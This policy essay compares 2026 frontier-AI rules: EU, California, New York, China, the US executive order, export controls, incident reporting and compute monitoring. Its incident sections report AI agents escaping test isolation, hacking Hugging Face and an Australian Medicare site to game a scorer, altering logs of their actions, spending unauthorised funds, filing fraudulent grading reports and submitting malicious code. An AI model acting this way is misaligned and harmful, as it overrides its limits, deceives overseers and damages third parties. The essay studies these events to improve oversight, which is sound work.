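The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply. Signatories promise to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time they release it, or up to fifteen working days later if they have sent an interim report. Signatories do not need the AI Office to approve the report before they release the model. Meta refused to sign and has to show compliance another way, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

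SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Besides the published documents, large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law sets no level of risk that would bar a release. But a large developer that breaks its own published framework also breaks the law, so its voluntary promises there are enforceable until it changes them. It can change them if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic has further limited the law's effect by writing a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its promises about pausing, as a voluntary document.

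The penalties in the EU and California differ far more than the duties do. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could face a $600 million fine in the EU. California's maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, an amount Anthropic was spending on computing power about every thirteen minutes in the summer of 2026. A large company is more likely to obey SB 53 to avoid the embarrassment of a public lawsuit by the state's attorney general than to avoid the fine.

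New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing amendments with the legislature, which passed them in 2026. The amendments removed the prohibition, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the text into line with California's law. The act also creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

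China has had something close to a licensing system since August 2023. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, and in practice it cannot launch until it has done both. Under the national standard for the assessment, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. Most of the risks concern matters such as political content, discrimination and privacy. A model that is very good at breaking into computers could still pass, and the rules exempt models that a company uses only internally. China's legal requirements are the strictest in form of the five regimes, but they apply mainly to what a model says to the public and much less to the catastrophic risks that the other four address.

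### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Pre-release testing in the United States used to depend on agreements between companies and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Anthropic and OpenAI had given it early access since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026 (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). By then Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability had alarmed officials. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June (Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)).

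The order gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The decision does not take biological capabilities into account, so a model that could help a terrorist grow a virus but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

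A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the designation. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run power grids or banks. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The release to partners may come well before the public release. If partners received a model on 1 March 2027 and the public on 1 April, officials could start testing on 30 January.

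Earlier drafts of the order had asked for 90 days instead of 30 (Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026)). Thirty days is probably enough for testing alone, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to break into the British government's hardest simulated network, but it is short for repairing any software flaws the model finds. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service lists possible gaps in the order, including a review too short to identify the risks, criteria that are too narrow, and developers that decline to take part. It also points out that collecting sensitive details of many models in one place would make the government's own systems a target.

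The last clause of this part of the order states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only that section, and another part of the order preserves any powers agencies already have under other laws, including export laws.

### What the government did between June and November

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used its export powers to send Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. Such a letter lets the department require one company to get a licence for a particular item without issuing a general rule. Anthropic needed a licence before giving its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own employees, so it shut off both models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's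 briefing, describes extending export controls to AI models and access to them as unprecedented.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the letter. The government withdrew the requirement on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *United States government adopted export control directive*, 2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the withdrawal came after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments.

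OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 during those weeks. On 26 June it gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked it to limit the release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Officials gave a broad launch "the green light" on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

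The voluntary framework that the June order called for was not finished until August. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the White House discussed it the next day with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, while smaller developers complained about being left out of a private rulebook. The framework excludes open models, including the Chinese ones that worry many officials (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). A voluntary agreement with American companies was never likely to reach Chinese developers, but excluding open models also means that there is no pre-release review of the models that are hardest to recall.

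Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. In November, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director nonetheless declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders still do not know which models the framework covers, who has a copy, or whether a developer that takes part may also share its model with a foreign government. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) raised these questions, among others, in October. The question about foreign governments matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute depends on early access to American models.

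### Is this licensing in practice?

Adam Conner wrote both that article and the Center for American Progress paper, so the two count as one opinion. He argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. In the paper, he calls the June letter a stark contradiction of the order's clause on licensing. The letter probably did not contradict the clause legally, because the Commerce Department relied on export powers that the clause did not cover. But after ten days, companies could no longer rely on the clause as a guide to what to expect.

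The evidence for his claim is uneven. The letter to Anthropic was literally a licence requirement, since it made certain transfers illegal without permission. But it covered only one company's models, arrived after their release and lasted 18 days. The case of GPT-5.6 is less clear. No rule made a full launch illegal, and OpenAI agreed to a request. But it agreed two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's best models off the market, and then seems to have waited for approval, so it may well have treated the request as an order.

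Both episodes also came before the framework existed, so they are good evidence of how the administration behaved in June and July but much weaker evidence of how it has applied the framework since August. OpenAI complied, so nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused. A company that released a covered model against the government's wishes would provide a real test.

"Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description of what happened to two companies in the early summer. The arrangement since August looks more like government notification backed by a threat. For developers this may be worse than an ordinary licence, which comes with a published standard, a deadline, reasons for a refusal and a right of appeal. In June, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* made this complaint about the action against Anthropic, calling it arbitrary because it rested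 on no formal test or agreed threshold. The current arrangement is not obviously better for the public either, because a real licensing system would also cover companies that prefer not to take part.

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) opposes the whole direction of policy, arguing that limits on release slow American companies and help Chinese ones sell competing models. The delays so far have been short. GPT-5.6 waited 12 days between the preview and the go-ahead, far less than the four to seven months by which open-weight models trail the best closed ones at cyber tasks. Uncertainty may do more harm than the delay, since a foreign customer who lost Fable 5 overnight has a reason to choose a supplier whose models the US government cannot cut off access to.

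### Secrecy, the NSA and political control

Critics of the order disagree on many points but share an objection to its secrecy. One commentator quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* saw the order as preparation for a licensing regime and called the classification of its details "egregious", arguing that the public and the companies' own staff have a right to know how the system works. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) pressed the administration to explain the framework. Heath (2026) warned in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, written before the action against Anthropic, that the order relied on broad executive discretion and avoided ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft and must answer comments on it.

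Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable because developers could otherwise train their models on them, and the hardest questions might help criminals. Those reasons hardly justify hiding who must be told about a model, how long officials may take to review it, or what happens if they dislike the result.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA. Its author, Mingyan Liu, reads the order as letting the agency's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. The threshold could be so high that it misses dangerous models, or so low that scarce testers are kept busy with harmless ones.

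Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations and that government agencies make the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and take no money from AI developers. But many of them depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be better at finding technical errors than at resisting political pressure. Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A small water company could then see whether it qualified, which would help solve the problem of volunteers and small firms never hearing about early access.

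Conner worries most about political pressure. Without public criteria, an administration could secretly make one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other's, or hold back a model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. He has no evidence that either has happened. But the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over a defence contract when it restricted the company's models, so even a justified decision was bound to look suspicious. The James Madison Institute, from the other side of American politics, shares his concern about the abuse of power but draws the opposite lesson. It expects any regulatory choke point to become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it, so it would keep to voluntary testing by CAISI, which needs no new law.

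Conner accepts that the executive may need to restrict a dangerous model at short notice and that the June action may even have been legitimate. He wants Congress to pass a statute granting a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, court review, and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Anthropic took much the same position on the day it was ordered to suspend access to its models, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process (*Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026)). Its chief executive has since proposed legislation.

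Voluntary testing is less open to abuse only if it stays voluntary, and the events of June suggest that an administration can find the power to stop a release when it wants to. This supports Conner's proposal for a statute. Export law already gives the government a way to block releases, so a statute would not create that power, and it could at least require officials to give reasons to a judge.

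### Free speech and control of weights

The First Amendment to the US Constitution could limit any such statute. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that a model's outputs are speech and not conduct, so the government may not decide which ones are allowed. A rule about weights differs from a rule about outputs because it stops a developer from publishing a file of numbers that no person can read. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but thinks any licensing regime for them should include First Amendment protections anyway.

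Courts faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when the American government required a licence to export encryption software and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his code. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed that the code was speech and the licensing system unlawful, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. Bernstein's supporters could argue that programmers read source code to learn from one another. Nobody reads model weights in this way, although researchers do study them. A government would also argue that it was restricting what the file does, as it might restrict a machine part.

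If courts treated model weights as speech, they would probably look to *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for approving films. The court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and carry the burden of proof there. A strong precautionary rule instead makes the developer prove that its model is safe. A short delay is easier to reconcile with *Freedman* than a ban is. A statute could give the government 30 days to test a model before its developer publishes the weights, after which officials would have to allow publication or show a judge their evidence. They might well lose in court if the test result was ambiguous.

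### The White House Accord

A voluntary promise avoids most of these constitutional problems. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

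*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the accord asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models. Internal controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during and after training, and should keep it from breaking into other systems. An internal team and an independent external auditor should each check that these controls work. An independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure that the company fixes the problems found. The accord covers more than Executive Order 14409 because it includes biological and chemical risks and asks for monitoring throughout training and deployment.

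The accord creates no legal duty, though its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

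The September document gave no dates, but the administration's AI task force agreed some with the signatories at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. The companies must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

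The auditors will start work up to a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, and a committee that meets on time may have no record of compliance to review. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also chooses its own auditors, who report to its board. METR's arrangement with Anthropic already goes further in one respect, because METR publishes its findings.

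## Incident reporting after release

Incident reporting lets governments and other developers learn about dangers that every test and audit missed. Bommasani and colleagues recommended a reporting system to California because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws lessons from nine case studies in safety-critical industries, defines an incident broadly as an event that harmed, or could have harmed, people, property or the environment. A near miss is an incident that caused no harm. A hazard is a condition that could lead to an incident, and a vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could exploit.

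The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved a hazard, vulnerabilities, a near miss and an incident. The hazard was OpenAI's testing of its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards and without its usual monitors. Software on its research network had vulnerabilities that let agents reach the internet. The near miss came in late May, when an agent got out during training but, as far as OpenAI has disclosed, harmed nobody. The incident came in July, when other agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

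Who should be told first depends partly on whether the report concerns a vulnerability or an incident. A company that finds a vulnerability in someone else's software normally tells the maker privately, so that the maker can fix it before criminals find out. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* allows publication without the maker's permission in some cases, such as when attackers are already exploiting the flaw or the maker does not respond. After an incident, the victim also needs to know what the intruder did, even if someone has already fixed the flaw.

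### Why aviation uses separate channels

Governments want incident reports for emergency response, learning and accountability. In an emergency, officials need a report within hours, even if parts of it turn out to be wrong. Investigators trying to learn from an event can wait longer, but they need a full account, including embarrassing mistakes. To hold a company accountable, officials need names and evidence that will stand up in court. A company that expects a lawsuit will probably let its lawyers decide what goes into the report, so the threat of punishment makes reports less useful for learning.

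American aviation handles this conflict by having separate agencies investigate accidents and punish violations. Airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident. The board looks for the cause, and courts may not admit its reports as evidence in a suit for damages. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) punishes violations.

Near misses in US aviation go to a confidential reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. Two years earlier, an airliner had crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Weeks before that crash, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly survived, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing their lessons. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though not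 for accidents or crimes.

It would be harder to offer AI developers the anonymity and waived penalties that pilots get for reporting incidents. An anonymous report about a runway could come from any of thousands of pilots, but so few companies train frontier models that one unusual detail may identify the developer. Pilots also risk their own lives, so they have a strong reason to be careful even without the threat of a fine, whereas a developer's mistakes mostly hurt other people. Waiving penalties therefore makes sense for near misses that a developer reports promptly, but it makes much less sense once someone outside the company has been harmed.

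### Who must report, and how quickly

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | State Office of Emergency Services | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
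| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers | The state, which is setting up an oversight office | Much the same as in California | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights law | Without undue delay |
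| EU Code of Practice | Developers that signed its safety chapter | The same | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

California's law covers very few near misses. Three of its four incident categories require actual harm, and the fourth, deception, excludes cases where a test was designed to provoke the deception. The European code's cybersecurity breach category is broader, since a breach can be serious without injuring anyone.

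California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, while the European code's starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. Neither starts when the incident happens, so a developer that monitors its models badly gets more time to report it.

China has approached incident reporting through emergency planning. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Separate guidelines for companies sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

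Reporting does not necessarily lead to an investigation. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the Office of Emergency Services to review each developer's report, but lets it choose whether to review reports from the public. The office or the attorney general may pass a developer's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The reporting section does not give the office power to stop a model.

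The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the California Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor anonymised, aggregated information once a year. Its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives the first due date as 1 January 2027. In Europe, a company that signed the code must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days. The Commission can use its wider powers to demand documents or restrict the model. Under the code, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies somewhat more willing to file one.

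### The agent incidents of 2026

Hugging Face learned of the July break-in before OpenAI did. It detected and stopped the intrusion, and on 16 July it announced that an AI agent had compromised its systems. OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July, OpenAI notified Hugging Face and publicly admitted that its own models were responsible.

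According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an OpenAI team noticed in late May that agents were communicating without permission and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand the significance of that finding, and the tests resumed. Clearer internal escalation might have prevented the break-in, even without a report to a government.

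Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. In August, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

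OpenAI (2026) first said, on 21 July, that the models broke in to obtain the answers to a test. Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. A reporting system that accepted only the first account would have recorded the wrong motive, and a developer relying on it might have hidden the answers without stopping its models from trying to cheat the scorer.

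The investigators did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own network, or how well the company responded. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. They took no payment, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unedited transcripts.

After the break-in, OpenAI searched its records for other cases. It acknowledged in a post that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents (quoted in Gizmodo, *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*). It published the first six reports under a new disclosure framework in September and had described 19 cases by 16 October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The earliest dated from January and the latest from 6 October. Most took place in May or June,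 and OpenAI took months to find them or make them public.

In one case, on 26 June, a model paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, and OpenAI found out in September. In another, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In the October case, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports on an evaluation. A company that relies on models to detect incidents therefore has to check those models too.

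Other organisations have had incidents. In July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute said no harm resulted and published its investigation, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in October. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

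### The Medicare breach and the legal deadlines

In June an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

Emails released by the Australian parliament show how slowly news of the breach spread. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates in Australian time. The breach happened on 19 June, and OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, about a "security vulnerability". The email went to an inbox meant for tips from the public, and agency staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the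 flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the United Nations about it on 23 September, and OpenAI apologised the following week (Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026)).

The email explained that an OpenAI model had found and used the flaw. But the company called this a vulnerability, which put an intrusion in the same queue as warnings about flaws nobody had yet exploited.

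The next table counts each deadline from 12 August, the latest date on which OpenAI can have discovered the breach.

| Rule | Report due by | Would it have required a report? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, critical infrastructure | 14 August | No, because there was no known serious and irreversible disruption |
| New York's RAISE Act | 15 August | No, because the law was not yet in force; under its amended definition, probably not in 2027 either |
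| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | Possibly |
| SB 53 | 27 August | Almost certainly not, because nobody was hurt and the agent is not known to have deceived OpenAI |

The AI Act sets no reporting deadline in days, and its definition of a serious incident does not clearly cover the theft of a small amount of non-public data. The code does cover serious cybersecurity breaches, and OpenAI has signed it. But the model was for internal use only, and the Act's duties mainly concern models that a company puts on the European market. OpenAI could also argue that the breach was not serious. A regulator could reply that the breach was serious regardless of what was taken, because an agent had broken into a government computer without anyone telling it to.

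New York's original bill was broader. It would have covered a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, if this gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Medicare breach might have met that definition, though one intrusion into a statistics website is weak evidence of such a risk.

Even a report filed on time might not have reached Australia. All these rules send reports to the developer's regulators, not the victim, and the reporting section of SB 53 does not mention foreign governments among the parties California may share reports with. To prevent a repeat of the Medicare case, a rule would have to make the developer tell the owner of the affected system directly.

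A shorter deadline would also have solved only part of the problem. Services Australia waited 83 days for the email. OpenAI did not know about the breach for up to 54 of those days, and for at least the last 29 it knew but had not told the agency. A 72-hour rule would have removed most of the delay after OpenAI learned of the breach, but it would not have helped OpenAI discover the breach sooner.

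### When the event never leaves the company

An agent might escape from its test environment into the company's research network, and staff might stop it before it reaches anyone outside. OpenAI was in roughly this position in early July, as far as the staff handling the problem knew. It is hard to decide whether such an event should count as an incident, because companies run dangerous tests to see models misbehave.

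California's reporting form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use, so the law does not exclude internal events. But if nobody is injured, only the deception category could apply. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. In the cases they saw, the aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. A company could argue that fooling a scorer is not deceiving the developer, and a regulator could answer that the scorer is one way the developer monitors its models. The regulator would still have to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

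*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the July break-in and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI has also filed a serious incident report under the EU's AI Act, though it is unclear whether the Act required one (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*).

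If companies had to report every bad result, they might run fewer tests, and regulators would receive reports of models doing what testers had asked them to do. But if companies never had to report internal events, regulators would lose the best warnings. The first unintended internet access happened on 26 May. If California had required a report of it within 15 days, and OpenAI had recognised it that day, the report would have been due on 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The report would have helped only if someone at the regulator had recognised the danger, which OpenAI's managers had missed.

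A reporting rule could instead depend on whether the agent crossed a boundary that the testers were relying on. An agent that gets from the test environment into the company's network has caused a near miss, even if it does no damage there. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report the events of May, but not ordinary test results, such as an agent hacking the practice target.

The British test shows another gap. The model reached a real project, which clearly made the event more than a test result, but a government institute was running the test. SB 53 requires the developer to report, and the developer may know less about the event than the tester.

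### Monitoring before reporting

Companies can report only the incidents they notice. After release, the developer of a hosted model can check how people and agents use it. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, describes a system that looks for agents misinterpreting their instructions when they handle sensitive data or make destructive changes. The system reviews the agents' reasoning and actions separately from the task and can stop a conversation, though some damage may already have been done. OpenAI warns that it can miss problems and flag legitimate work.

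Serious incidents are difficult to monitor for when they are rare. Suppose that agents complete a million tasks and take a seriously unauthorised action in 100 of them. A monitor catches 95 of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless tasks, or about 5,000. Fewer than 2% of the flags are real incidents. If each flag takes ten minutes to check, staff need about 850 hours to check them all. They also have to look at users' data, so better monitoring involves some loss of privacy.

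Before July, OpenAI monitored many training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a very severe alert is false.

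The developer of an open-weight model cannot see how it is used on other people's computers. Incident reports therefore have to come from users, victims or the companies that host the model, and a victim may not be able to tell which model an attacker used.

### Under-reporting and confidentiality

The published cases are probably a small share of the total. *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report that in September OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Many of these may be trivial, and nobody outside the companies can say how many would count as incidents under a common definition.

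*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that companies now decide for themselves how, when and what to report. This makes comparisons between developers misleading. OpenAI's 19 cases do not prove that its models behave worse than others, because a company that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds will have a longer list than one that does neither. METR's review of frontier risks found dozens of incidents across all the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones more deeply.

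Disclosure can also bring legal trouble. California's attorney general opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and then subpoenaed it for more information about its security (Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The state had good reason to act after the attack on Hugging Face, but other developers may decide it is safer to publish less. A mandatory rule with penalties for failing to report would weaken that incentive, provided that someone could discover the unreported incidents. Employees can report under California's whistleblower rules, and Amodei wants embedded evaluators to report incidents as part of their job.

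Confidentiality encourages companies to report incidents and hides unfixed flaws from criminals, but it can also prevent other developers from learning from those incidents. Amodei argues that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Companies can do so only because OpenAI and the outside investigators published so much detail. As in aviation, a regulator could send technical warnings to other developers quickly and publish the full account once the flaws have been fixed.

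An incident hotline between the American and Chinese governments is for emergencies. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign ministry may look like a spy, and its home government may need to explain within hours that nobody ordered the attack. Amodei's plan for slowing AI development includes coordination with authoritarian governments, but he stresses that their compliance is hard to verify. A hotline requires less trust than a limit on development because each side can benefit from a warning without inspecting the other's laboratories.

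A call between governments helps only if someone answers and the officials on the line know what happened. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. If the agent in the Medicare case had entered a Chinese government website on 19 June and Chinese officials had called Washington that day, American officials might not have been able to give a reliable answer, because OpenAI may not have known about it for another 54 days.

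## Monitoring computing power

An incident report reaches officials only after a model exists and something has gone wrong. Monitoring computing power can warn them earlier, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Officials can count chips because they are physical objects that someone has to make, ship, house and power, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm in seconds. The AI supply chain is also unusually concentrated. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many of its steps have only one to three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 for each type of equipment that nuclear exporters control.

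A government can monitor where the chips are, who rents them, how much computing power a data centre contains, or what a particular training run did. It can know any one of these without knowing the others, though people often confuse them.

| Measure | What it reveals | What it costs in privacy and trade secrets | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Roughly where each chip is | Little, since it shows nothing about the work | Export licences are US law; location checks are in a bill |
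| Cloud customer checks | Who rents large amounts of computing power, and who owns the renter | Customers' identity and ownership, and sometimes their purpose | US law for Chinese and some other customers of overseas data centres; reporting of suspected misuse is a bill |
| Data-centre declaration | Owner, place and capacity | Expansion plans, and the location of valuable targets | A US requirement until January 2025; now a proposal |
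| Verification of a training run | Whether a developer trained what it said it did | Potentially the weights, data and methods | Proposal |

### The size of a large run

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, which was the standard chip for training in 2024. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so a run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, needs:

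10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, so the run draws about 45 megawatts. When Belfield wrote in September 2024, such a run would have been the largest ever. Two years later, Epoch AI estimated that the largest operating AI data centre, Elon Musk's Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts for its computers, enough for 21 such runs at once.

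| Operations in the run | Chips needed for 90 days | Power | Share of Colossus 2's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | 0.5% |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | 5% |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 450 megawatts | 48% |

Newer chips do more work per watt, so the real shares are smaller. A developer could also spread the run of 10²⁶ operations over a year, using about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts. Officials who looked for unusually large buildings or electricity bills would easily find Colossus 2 but would miss this run, because many data centres that train no frontier models use as much power.

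### Where the chips are

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, though the strictness of the rules has varied. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a worldwide licensing system, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Trump administration never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The government now allows exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, but not the newer Blackwell generation. Since 19 November, exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment.

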